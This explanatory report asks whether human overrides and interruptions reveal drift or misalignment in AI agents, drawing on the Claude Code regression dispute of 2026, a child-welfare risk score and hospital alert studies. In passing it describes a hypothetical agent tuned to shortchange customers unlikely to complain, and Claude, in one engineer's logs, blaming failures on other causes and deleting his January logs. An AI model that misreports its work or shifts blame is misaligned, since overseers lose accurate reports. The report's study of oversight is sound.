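# Human overrides as a warning of drift or misalignment in deployed AI agents

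## What is an override, and what might a cluster of them signal?

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as looking up records, calling other programs, and drafting or taking an action. Many organisations have people check some of this work before or while it takes effect. An override is a human decision that rejects, replaces, edits or stops an agent's output or action. Several researchers have proposed using the record of overrides as an early warning. If staff start correcting an agent unusually often on one kind of task, the agent may have changed, or it may be doing something its operators never intended.

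A retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent retrieves the order history, drafts a reply and proposes a sum, and a member of staff accepts, edits or rejects the draft. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the agent asks for review because the proposed credit exceeds a policy threshold. The reviewer changes both the wording and the amount, and the new amount is high enough to need a second reviewer.

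Suppose the agent writes 1,000 drafts in a week, and staff review 400 and override 40. The override rate is 10%, because it counts only the drafts that staff reviewed. Dividing by all 1,000 drafts would give 4%, a figure that falls whenever the retailer reviews less. The override rate also depends on which drafts staff review. Shahid and colleagues sketch a policy under which routine drafts get a full check if the agent's confidence is below 0.70, a spot check if it is below 0.85, and sampling or no check above that. Staff would then review mostly the agent's least confident drafts, so the override rate would be a poor guide to mistakes in its more confident drafts.

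A baseline is the override rate to expect for a kind of case if nothing has changed. If staff normally override 8% of drafts about late deliveries, they should override about 8 of every 100 they review. If they override 24 of 100 in one week, those cases form an override cluster, which is a group of cases that are alike in task, time, user or reviewer and have more overrides than the baseline predicts. The late-delivery cases are a slice, a subset that shares some feature. A cluster in a small slice can be hard to see in the overall override rate.

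### Drift and misalignment

Agent drift and misalignment can each occur without the other. Drift is a change over time in how an agent handles the same kind of task, whether caused by the model, prompt, tools, memory or environment. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what developers, operators or users intend, for reasons other than lack of ability.

Suppose the order database starts returning prices in cents instead of euros, and the agent proposes refunds a hundred times too large. This is drift without misalignment, because the agent is still trying to do what the retailer asked. An agent can also be misaligned from its first day, for example if the developers rewarded low payouts when they tuned it and it has always offered less money to customers who seem unlikely to complain. Its behavior hasn't drifted, so a chart of overrides over time stays flat, and only a comparison between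 groups of customers could reveal the pattern. An agent that has always misread handwritten receipts is neither drifting nor misaligned, though staff will override it often.

### Events that logs merge

A user can override a finished draft by rejecting it entirely or by editing it and keeping part. The natural denominator for both is the number of drafts that somebody read. An interruption stops the agent mid-task, before there is a finished output to judge, so its denominator should be the actions or stretches of work that somebody was watching. Interruptions are also harder to interpret, because the user may have changed her mind.

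An escalation passes the case to someone else. If a reviewer escalates, nobody has overridden anything until the next person decides. If the agent asks for help, recording the request as an override makes a more cautious agent look worse. A later reversal, such as a supervisor taking back a refund that a colleague approved last week, points to an error that the first review missed. Counting it among this week's overrides dates the error to the wrong week.

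CHAP, a draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents, has separate entries for approval, rejection, override, abstention, escalation and rollback. According to the draft, existing systems often save only the final text after an edit, and a deliberate abstention can look the same as a timeout. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for air traffic controllers, who may accept a recommendation, override it, adjust its parameters, ask a colleague to verify it, switch the function off or escalate.

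Even a clean category of edits mixes rewordings of the agent's decision with replacements of it. For example, one reviewer might soften the tone of a refund refusal, while another might grant the refund. CHAP therefore attaches an optional flag, "intent preserved", to each override record, next to the exact changes, the reviewer's name and the stated reason. The flag is true if the reviewer reworded the same decision and false if the reviewer replaced it with a different one. Shahid and colleagues suggest, from reasoning about the design rather than from measured results, that many rewordings indicate a problem with how the agent communicates, many replacements indicate a problem with its judgement, and the two problems need different fixes.

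A true-or-false field also makes the line look sharper than it is. In the protocol's sample record, the reviewer warms up the tone of a reply about a damaged order and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. The flag on that record is true, but another reviewer might well call the extra credit a new decision. Whoever deploys the protocol decides what the flag means, so two teams could produce different replacement rates from identical edits.

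### Why people override

A replaced decision doesn't by itself show why the person disagreed. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides into five types by the source of the disagreement. Its setting is clinical software that recommends treatments for chronic disease, not a language-model agent, but the types also apply to the refund desk. The clinical examples below come from the paper and mostly concern starting a heart-failure drug; the refund examples are invented.

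| Type | Source of the disagreement | Clinical example | Refund counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The person knows something the system does not | The patient admits to not taking a medicine, and the chart does not show it | The customer has phoned to say that the parcel arrived |
| Judgment | Same information, different conclusion | An experienced internist refuses the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reviewer reads the same file and suspects fraud |
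| Workflow | Agreement in principle, but time, staff or tools stand in the way | No time to counsel the patient in this visit | The payment system is down, so the reviewer sends a voucher |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's sign-off | A new rule caps goodwill credits |
| Capability | The person lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient elsewhere | A new employee rejects a cross-border refund she does not know how to process |

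Only a judgment override is a direct assessment of the agent's decision. A cluster of context overrides suggests that the agent is missing input, which may itself be drift if a data feed has broken. Protocol overrides tend to rise sharply on the day a rule changes. Workflow and capability overrides depend on the staff and their tools. A system that learned from these as if they were assessments of its decisions could stop giving correct but difficult advice. Singh and colleagues call this effect suppression bias.

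Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so an analyst has to infer the type from patterns, such as whether inexperienced staff produce most of the overrides, and the inference can be wrong. Singh and colleagues developed the scheme while working on a live deployment and write that its specific predictions are still being validated.

Acceptances are ambiguous too. In one illustration, a clinician accepts 95% of all recommendations without weighing them, so her agreement is almost no evidence of whether a given recommendation was right.

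### Three quantities behind one rate

Reviewers can therefore err in both directions, and a short identity keeps the pieces apart. Let *e* be the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override) and *f* the false override rate (the share of acceptable outputs that they override anyway). Then:

override rate = *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

If a fraction *e* of reviewed drafts are wrong, and reviewers override a fraction *c* of the wrong drafts and a fraction *f* of the acceptable ones, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. To use this formula, a team has to decide beforehand what counts as wrong, including whether a draft with the right decision but clumsy wording does.

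More errors raise the rate as long as reviewers override wrong outputs more readily than acceptable ones. More careful reading raises it with no change in the agent, because reviewers find errors that were there all along. More needless corrections raise it as well, perhaps because a new supervisor dislikes the agent's style. Invented figures for the refund desk show how these movements can imitate or hide one another:

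| Situation | *e* | *c* | *f* | Override rate | Wrong drafts accepted, as a share of all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 4% |
| Errors double | 20% | 60% | 5% | 16.0% | 8% |
| False overrides rise | 10% | 60% | 11% | 15.9% | 4% |
| Reviewers catch more | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 1% |
| Errors double, catch rate halves | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10.0% | 14% |

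The total number of overrides is almost the same whether the agent's errors double or reviewers make more needless corrections. In the last row, the agent's error rate has doubled, but the override rate has fallen slightly because reviewers are also checking less carefully. More than three times as many wrong refunds now get through.

The same formula can be written as *f* + *e*·(*c* − *f*), so each extra percentage point of errors changes the override rate by *c* − *f* points, which is 0.55 with the starting values. If reviewers override wrong and acceptable drafts equally often, this difference is zero and the rate contains no information about errors. The rate is also harder to interpret when errors are rare. With *e* at 2% and the other starting values unchanged, the override rate is 6.1%, and about four in five of those overrides are of acceptable drafts.

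A team cannot work out three unknown numbers from one observed number. It needs to measure at least some of them separately, for instance by placing seeded errors (known faults) in the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### From credit scoring to agents

Banks had to interpret overrides long before language models existed. In credit scoring, an override occurs when staff accept an applicant the automated system rejected or turn down one it approved, according to the Open Risk Manual, a wiki on risk management. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The guidance treated frequent overrides as a reason to suspect that the model needed revision.

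On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and outcomes analysis as comparing model outputs with real results. Neither passage mentions overrides. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but says a bank's general risk management should still guide the controls on such systems.

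The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same change, also withdraws the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. It stresses that the new text is not enforceable and announces a planned request for information on how banks use AI, including agents. Anyone who cites SR 11-7 as authority for monitoring an agent's override rate is therefore citing a withdrawn document whose replacement excludes agents.

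The idea has returned in research proposals. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes that institutions record every exchange between an expert and an AI system in eight standard fields, including the type of task, two scores for agreement with policy and evidence, and whether the expert overrode the output. A high override rate in one type of task would signal systematic misalignment with expert judgement and prompt a review. Tempest-Walters puts more weight on the corrections themselves, because if experts keep replacing the same recommendation with the same alternative, the institution learns what is wrong as well as where. "Misalignment" here covers any systematic disagreement with experts or policy, including disagreement caused by the system's incompetence, so it is wider than the sense defined above.

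The paper's one demonstration does not test the override signal. A language model scored treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients twice, and its policy and evidence scores were fairly stable between the runs. Tempest-Walters reconstructed the overrides from a published study instead of observing any. Tempest-Walters also concedes that experts who see a low score may override because of it, and that experts scrutinize high-stakes cases more closely whatever the quality of the output. The proposed interface worsens the first problem because it offers the override button where the scoring model has already given an output a low score, so clusters of overrides would partly reproduce the model's scores.

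Gaube and colleagues come closest to treating a cluster of overrides as a warning. Their paper, which came from a 2025 seminar on human oversight, offers a template for documenting who watches an AI system and how. In its worked example on brain scans, senior clinicians and safety staff look each week or month for "clusters of clinician overrides or discrepancies", alongside incident reports, technical faults and changes in alert rates. They then have to separate random variation from bias or drift, and ask whether the model, the data, the interface, the workload or poor training is responsible. The template gives no statistical method for these tasks, and the example is only an illustration, with no data on whether such clusters have ever exposed a fault.

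Shahid and colleagues also propose counting overrides by model version, task, policy and reviewer role, but they too don't test whether the counts reveal faults. They warn that reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed, and that an override is not automatically correct. Yet their sample rule for letting an agent work with less review includes a maximum override rate. An agent can stay below that maximum because it makes few errors or because its reviewers catch few of them. The rule's other conditions, which include no critical incidents and a human sign-off, don't measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

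## Did user interruptions reveal the decline of Claude Code in early 2026?

Hardly anyone has tested whether human overrides warn of problems in a working agent. The closest case is a public dispute from spring 2026 about Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands on a programmer's machine, often for many minutes without help, and the programmer can interrupt it by pressing Escape. In one heavy user's logs, these interruptions rose twelvefold in two months. Three weeks after the figures became public, Anthropic confirmed that several of its own changes had made Claude Code worse. The rise coincided with a real fault, but the logs are too messy to show how much of it the fault caused.

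### The log analysis of 2 April

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public bug tracker on 2 April 2026 (date from vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*). She wrote that the agent had been getting worse since February and that nobody could trust it with complex engineering anymore. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post linked the GitHub account to her and that Claude generated the report attached to the issue.

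The data in Laurenzo's report probably came from another engineer, Ben Vanik. A public copy posted under the GitHub account benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, is introduced as "Produced by claude based on my extensive data", and a closing note credits "Ben" with building the tools behind it. Vanik works with Laurenzo on IREE, an open-source compiler project, according to vibecodehq, and three of the four projects in the logs have IREE in their names. The counts in the copy match those that InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives for Laurenzo's report. The figures therefore appear to describe one engineer's sessions. The only evidence about the rest of the team is Laurenzo's remark, quoted by TechRadar, that every senior engineer had reported similar experiences.

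The logs cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. A tool call is a single step by the agent, such as opening a file, changing it or running a test. The report divides the two months into four periods and labels them good, transition, degraded and late.

| Period | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|---|
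| 30 January–12 February (good) | 0.9 | 6.6 | 72 (6.2% of edits) |
| 13 February–7 March (transition) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3,476 (24.2%) |
| 8–23 March (degraded) | 5.9 | 2.0 | 5,028 (33.7%) |
| 24 March–1 April (late) | 11.4 | no figure for the period | no figure for the period |

An interruption means the user pressed Escape while Claude was working. benvanik treats each one as a sign that the user saw a mistake, but the log doesn't record why the user interrupted.

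Reads per edit is the number of times Claude opened a file for each time it changed one. When the ratio was 6.6, Claude checked related files, tests and earlier uses of a function before editing, but by 2.0 it mostly read only the file it was about to edit. The ratio doesn't depend on human judgement, so it's useful alongside the interruption rate, which depends on the person as well as the agent. The last column counts edits to files that Claude hadn't opened in its recent steps. In some of these edits, Claude put new code between a comment and the function it described.

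The fourth measure comes from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to end its turn. The script searches Claude's last message for about 50 phrases, such as "not caused by my", "known limitation" and "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and sends Claude an instruction to continue. benvanik reports no blocks before 8 March and 173 in the 17 days from that date, with a peak of 43 on 18 March. In 73 of these, the largest category, Claude had blamed a failure on something other than its own changes. In another 40, it had asked permission to continue. A block isn't quite an override, because no person decides each case. But the engineer added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script automates corrections that he would otherwise have typed.

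He also proposed that Anthropic track such corrections across all its users as a "canary", so that it would notice a decline before people filed bug reports.

### The dispute over hidden reasoning

The report attributed the decline to a reduction in the intermediate reasoning that Claude writes before it acts, which Anthropic calls thinking. The logs contain all of this text until 4 March. It disappeared from them over the following week, and more than half was missing on 8 March, when the report's transition period ends and its degraded period begins. Each block of reasoning also has a signature, a string whose length closely tracks the length of the text (a correlation of 0.971 over 7,146 pairs). From the signatures, benvanik estimated that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and about 600 after 12 March. He argued that the disappearance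 of the text kept users from noticing the reduction.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the issue and posted the same reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that removing the text was "a UI-only change". Claude still reasoned as before, he said, but the interface no longer showed the reasoning, which saved the time needed to summarise it. Logs stored on the user's machine would then contain no reasoning, and Claude might have mistaken the missing text for a lack of reasoning when it analysed them.

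Cherny named two other changes that did affect reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude began to set its own thinking time for each task. On 3 March (the postmortem gives 4 March), Anthropic made medium effort the default for that model. He defended this setting as the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and said they had been notified of it in a dialog.

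His objection affects only part of the analysis, because the logs record interruptions, reads and edits whether or not they contain the reasoning. By the report's estimates, the reasoning had also shortened by about two-thirds while all the text was still visible, so a change of display can't have produced that drop. But the same estimates fit poorly with benvanik's explanation. The estimated length barely changed between the first days of March (about 560 characters) and the second half of the month (about 600), while interruptions kept rising.

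On 14 April the cause was still in dispute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described complaints from many developers and widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. A company spokesperson said Anthropic doesn't degrade its models to serve demand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, was among those who complained, saying Claude had been sloppy and repetitive for two weeks. He had set effort to its maximum, so a lower default effort setting couldn't have caused the problems he described.

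### Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| In force | Change | Sessions it reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March–7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, where users kept the default | Claude seemed less intelligent |
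| 26 March–10 April | Removal of old reasoning, with a bug | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions resumed after more than an hour idle | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| 16–20 April | Instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long Claude thinks. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, Claude was much faster on most tasks at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the higher one.

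The second change was supposed to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude Code normally sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn, including Claude's earlier reasoning, and a cache of recent text keeps the cost down. After an hour without activity the cache no longer helps, so the software was meant to drop the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working while it lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. If the user sent a message in the middle of a step, the software dropped the current reasoning too. The shortened requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. This fault was unrelated to the effort setting, and its dates would fit Papailiopoulos's two bad weeks.

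The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company then withdrew the line.

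Each fault got past Anthropic's checks for a different reason. Its tests had shown that medium effort reduced performance, but the company judged the loss acceptable. Its usual tests of the prompt were too narrow to show the 3% drop. The caching bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displays thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ also points out that staff were using different builds from customers. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause.

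Anthropic treated idle sessions as a corner case, but some customers routinely work in them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a short comment with the same title as the postmortem, Willison (2026) reports that he had 11 idle sessions open on his machine after closing dozens more, and estimates that he did more prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

Each change therefore affected a different share of traffic on its own schedule. A programmer who had chosen high effort and finished every session in one sitting would have avoided all the faults until 16 April. One who kept the default and returned to sessions after a long break would have met two faults at once between 26 March and 7 April. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad and inconsistent degradation. The company had started to investigate in early March but at first found the reports hard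 to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

A fault that affects only some users is harder to see in feedback totaled over all users. Anthropic knew when it had made the first change, so splitting the feedback by effort setting might have revealed that change's effect early. The caching bug would have shown up most clearly if the feedback had been split by time since the last message, but few people would think to do that before they knew about the bug.

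Outside measurements of the decline are scarce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, judged by defects, security problems and completed tasks. This supports the users' complaints, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the team calculated it. The article also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7 and 51% with the older Opus 4.1. Those figures compare models and are almost equal, so they are not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March.

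### How well do the interruptions fit the faults?

The logs end on 1 April, so they don't cover the instruction to write less. The lower effort default applied throughout the degraded period, and the caching bug was also present for the last seven of the late period's nine days. Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls rose both times, from 1.9 to 5.9 and then to 11.4.

However, the interruption rate had already doubled in the transition period, and 19 of that period's 23 days came before 4 March. This is weaker evidence of an earlier decline than it looks, because the rate pools all the tool calls in the period, and benvanik's busiest day was 7 March. If most of the calls came in the last few days, most of the extra interruptions may have come then too.

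Weekly figures show that reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the changes in the postmortem. The new model and its variable thinking time, both introduced on 9 February, may be the cause, although Anthropic doesn't count either as a fault. The work may also have changed. The ratio fell 71%, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 a week later, within the period that the report labels good. In percentage terms, that's as large as the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 on which the report bases its case. An agent reads a lot when a project begins and edits more once the work is under way, so the ratio can change a lot even when nothing is wrong.

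It's also unclear whether either confirmed fault affected these sessions. The report doesn't give their effort settings, and an engineer who had already chosen a higher setting would have kept it when the default changed. A change in how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the caching bug in most command-line sessions. If that was the display change Cherny described, it had applied to all of this engineer's sessions since 12 March, and the final jump in interruptions needs another explanation.

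#### A small baseline

The figures imply roughly 15 interruptions in the two-week good period and about 570 in the 16-day degraded period. In the good period, the 72 unread edits were 6.2% of all edits, so there were about 1,160 edits. Edits were 7.1% of tool calls, which gives about 16,000 calls, at 0.9 interruptions per 1,000 calls. The estimate for the degraded period uses the same arithmetic, starting from 5,028 unread edits, which imply about 14,900 edits in total.

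Fifteen interruptions are enough to rule out a true rate near 5.9 if they were independent of one another, but they are too few to show much about what was normal for this engineer. Three or four extra presses of the Escape key on one difficult afternoon would have raised the baseline by about a quarter.

#### A change in supervision

The engineer also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he scaled up to between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects, and after 8 March he went back to supervising a single session. Someone running ten agents can interrupt only the ones he is watching, so switching to one agent, where he sees nearly every step, raises the catch rate in the earlier formula. He will then interrupt more often per 1,000 tool calls even if the agent makes mistakes at the same rate.

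If the four periods together make up the 234,760 tool calls, only about 13,000 fall in the late period, which lasted nine days. At 11.4 interruptions per 1,000 calls, that is about 16 interruptions a day, down from about 36 in the degraded period. The rate doubled because the agent's activity fell even more than the number of interruptions. This doesn't clear Claude, since the engineer says he cut back because its work had become so poor. If so, part of the rise in the rate resulted from his response to the problem.

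The stop hook may have added interruptions too. Without the hook, the engineer could say no when Claude paused to ask whether it should continue. The hook made Claude keep working instead, and one of its messages reads, "The user will interrupt if they want you to stop."

#### The counts themselves

The rise in stop-hook blocks from zero is the least useful figure in the report. The script couldn't block anything until it was installed, and benvanik gives no installation date and doesn't mention running the phrase list over older logs. The list grew with each new incident, so later messages were checked against more phrases. It also matches "existing bug" and "pre-existing" anywhere in a message, so a correct statement about an old bug counts as a violation.

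Claude wrote the report, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The five categories of blocks add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, but the stated total is 173. A larger discrepancy is that the report lists 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 requests to the model. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the February request data must be incomplete, and the reported 80-fold increase in requests in March can't be right. Other February counts may have similar gaps. Claude had also deleted logs of much of the engineer's work in January, when he remembers the agent still performing as he expected, so the comparison between periods starts only on 30 January.

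### What the interruptions got right

The decline was still real. Many users with different projects and habits complained in the same weeks, and Anthropic confirmed faults that would produce much of what they described. InfoQ concludes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely match those faults, though the postmortem doesn't verify every claim. The first diagnosis was also partly right, because Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and the caching bug did discard reasoning. If Cherny's account is correct, the mistake was to treat the hidden text as evidence that reasoning had been cut.

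The interruption rate has not been tested as an early warning. The engineer calculated it only after he was convinced that Claude had declined, and by then Anthropic had been investigating for weeks. Anthropic credits the fixes to people who sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The remedies it lists include broader tests, slower rollouts and more staff using the public version, but not monitoring of interruptions or similar corrections.

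The faults also lay outside the model. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems. This was therefore agent drift, caused by a default setting, a bug in session handling and a line of instructions. A team that recorded only which model it was using could not have linked a rise in interruptions to any recorded change, because its logs would have shown Opus 4.6 both before and after 4 March.

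## Do people override more often where a system is wrong?

One engineer's interruptions of Claude Code rose in the same weeks as real faults, but his logs don't record which of the agent's steps were wrong. A proper test has to identify the errors independently of the person's reaction. The best evidence comes from two older kinds of system, a statistical risk score for child-welfare calls and hospital software that warns clinicians according to fixed rules. Although neither is a language-model agent, they can still show whether people override wrong outputs more readily than acceptable ones, as they must if overrides are to serve as a warning of drift or misalignment.

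### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score at its child-welfare hotline. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. The software uses administrative records, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history, to estimate the chance that a child will later be placed outside the home and the chance of another call about the child. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If a placement score reaches 18, the case becomes a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

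After the launch, a fault in the live database queries returned zeros for items that families did have on record, so some displayed scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with recalculated, correct ones. The fault created a natural experiment, because it showed child-protection staff false risk scores that nobody could ethically have shown them on purpose. The sample of 11,802 calls excluded those that the county must investigate by law and those about families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make on them. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones.

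Workers overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general. They dropped 34% of all cases the screen showed as mandatory, and 43% of those shown as mandatory only because of the fault.

The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The visits matter as evidence because the corrected score is only a prediction, and a worker who agrees with it could still be wrong about the family.

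Workers were less likely to override scores that were too high. Except in the highest score range, they screened in overestimated cases about as often as cases with a correct score.

#### How did the workers know?

They had information from the phone call and could open the same administrative records that the software was misreading. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the access to information and the earlier experience helped, though a retrospective study can't separate their effects.

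Workers who relied mainly on the call and the records would have produced this pattern even without noticing that a score was wrong. A false zero can only replace an existing entry, so families with underestimated scores tended to have something on file. A worker who read the file would have had a reason to investigate, which may be why workers corrected underestimates better than overestimates.

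Among cases that should have been mandatory, workers screened in about the same share whatever placement score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is odd because the share for this group had risen from 58% to 71% after the launch, so the score clearly influenced some decisions. The underestimated families may have had unusually full records, in which case workers might have investigated most of them without any score.

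#### Would the overrides have exposed the fault?

The county discovered the fault some time after launch, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't credit the overrides with the discovery. They suggest workers might have spotted the fault if the screen had also shown the inputs to the score.

The overall override rate would have been a weak warning that more labels were wrong. Suppose a fifth of the mandatory labels were wrong. Workers must then have overridden about 32% of the correct labels to produce the overall rate of 34%. If the share of wrong labels had then doubled, the overall rate would have risen only to about 36%. Workers had good reasons to drop correctly scored cases, such as a recent investigation or details from the call, and the county didn't expect them to follow the score every time. These legitimate overrides would have hidden most of the increase in wrong labels.

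### Why hospital override rates reveal so little

Hospital software interrupts clinicians with alerts, for example when a new prescription may interact with a drug the patient already takes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses also checked the clinician's reason for overriding against the patient's chart and published guidelines to judge whether the override was appropriate.

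| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug–drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The last range is too narrow, because the review also lists a study in which only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate.

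Similar override rates can hide large differences in how often people are right to override an alert. In a 2016 intensive-care study, clinicians overrode about 87% of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate. In a 2017 study, also in intensive care, clinicians overrode about 92%, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate.

An override rate near 90% also has little room to rise. If clinicians override 90% of valid alerts and 98% of faulty ones, an increase in the faulty share from 10% to 30% raises the override rate only from 90.8% to 92.4%. The same increase would raise the override rate by 11 points with the refund desk's starting catch rate and false override rate.

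Clinicians make many of these overrides without disagreeing with the alert. Poly and colleagues list "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended" among the most common reasons for overriding drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians who give these reasons dismiss the alert but follow its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. They said they would order a different dose in only 11 cases.

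The rate depends on the department as well. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 3 of 75 alerts, and rheumatologists overrode 64 of 112. Part of the gap may come from how many patients had taken such a painkiller before. Across all departments, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had and, by subtraction, about 4% for those who had not. A baseline for these alerts would have to separate the two groups, or a department that treats many previous users would look like an unusual cluster of overrides.

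### Broken rules in the comments

Clinicians can often type a comment when they override an alert. A student reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, happened to notice how angry some of the comments were. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then checked systematically whether the complaints were justified.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them collected ten or more comments. One researcher read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 and compared them with patient records and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the verdicts. They called a rule broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic, and improvable if the logic did not account for an important fact in the patient's chart. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, which together make up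 62.5% of the 120 rules they investigated and 27% of the 282 that fired.

The comments often pointed to the cause. One rule warned about patients on digoxin, a heart drug, if their potassium was low or nobody had measured it recently. Clinicians objected that they could see a normal result. The rule fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule kept recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who already took one called carvedilol. The drug list filed carvedilol under a related class that the rule didn't check.

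Reading every comment takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways to rank the faulty rules first. They started by ranking rules by comments per alert, expecting bad rules to attract more comments. Next they ranked rules by the share of comments that showed signs of frustration, such as certain words and punctuation. Finally, they trained a simple text classifier on comments that a researcher had labelled as worth investigating or not.

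Ranking rules by comment frequency did worse than chance. Faults were so common in this group that a random list of 20 rules would have contained 12 or 13 faulty ones, but the 20 most-commented rules contained only 8. Ranking by a list of frustrated words found 16, and ranking by the classifier found 17. The hospital group kept the word list because it was much less work than the classifier, and now emails all comments to the responsible team every day with the cranky ones highlighted.

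This is the strongest evidence that the content of overrides can locate faults, but the figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. A rule counted as "broken" after a single misfire. Aaron and colleagues also used the comments to decide what to investigate, so they were more likely to find faults in rules that drew pointed complaints, and they concede that their rankings predict faults only by proxy. They didn't examine rules with few or no comments. Comment frequency also differs from the override rate, which they didn't test as a way to rank rules.

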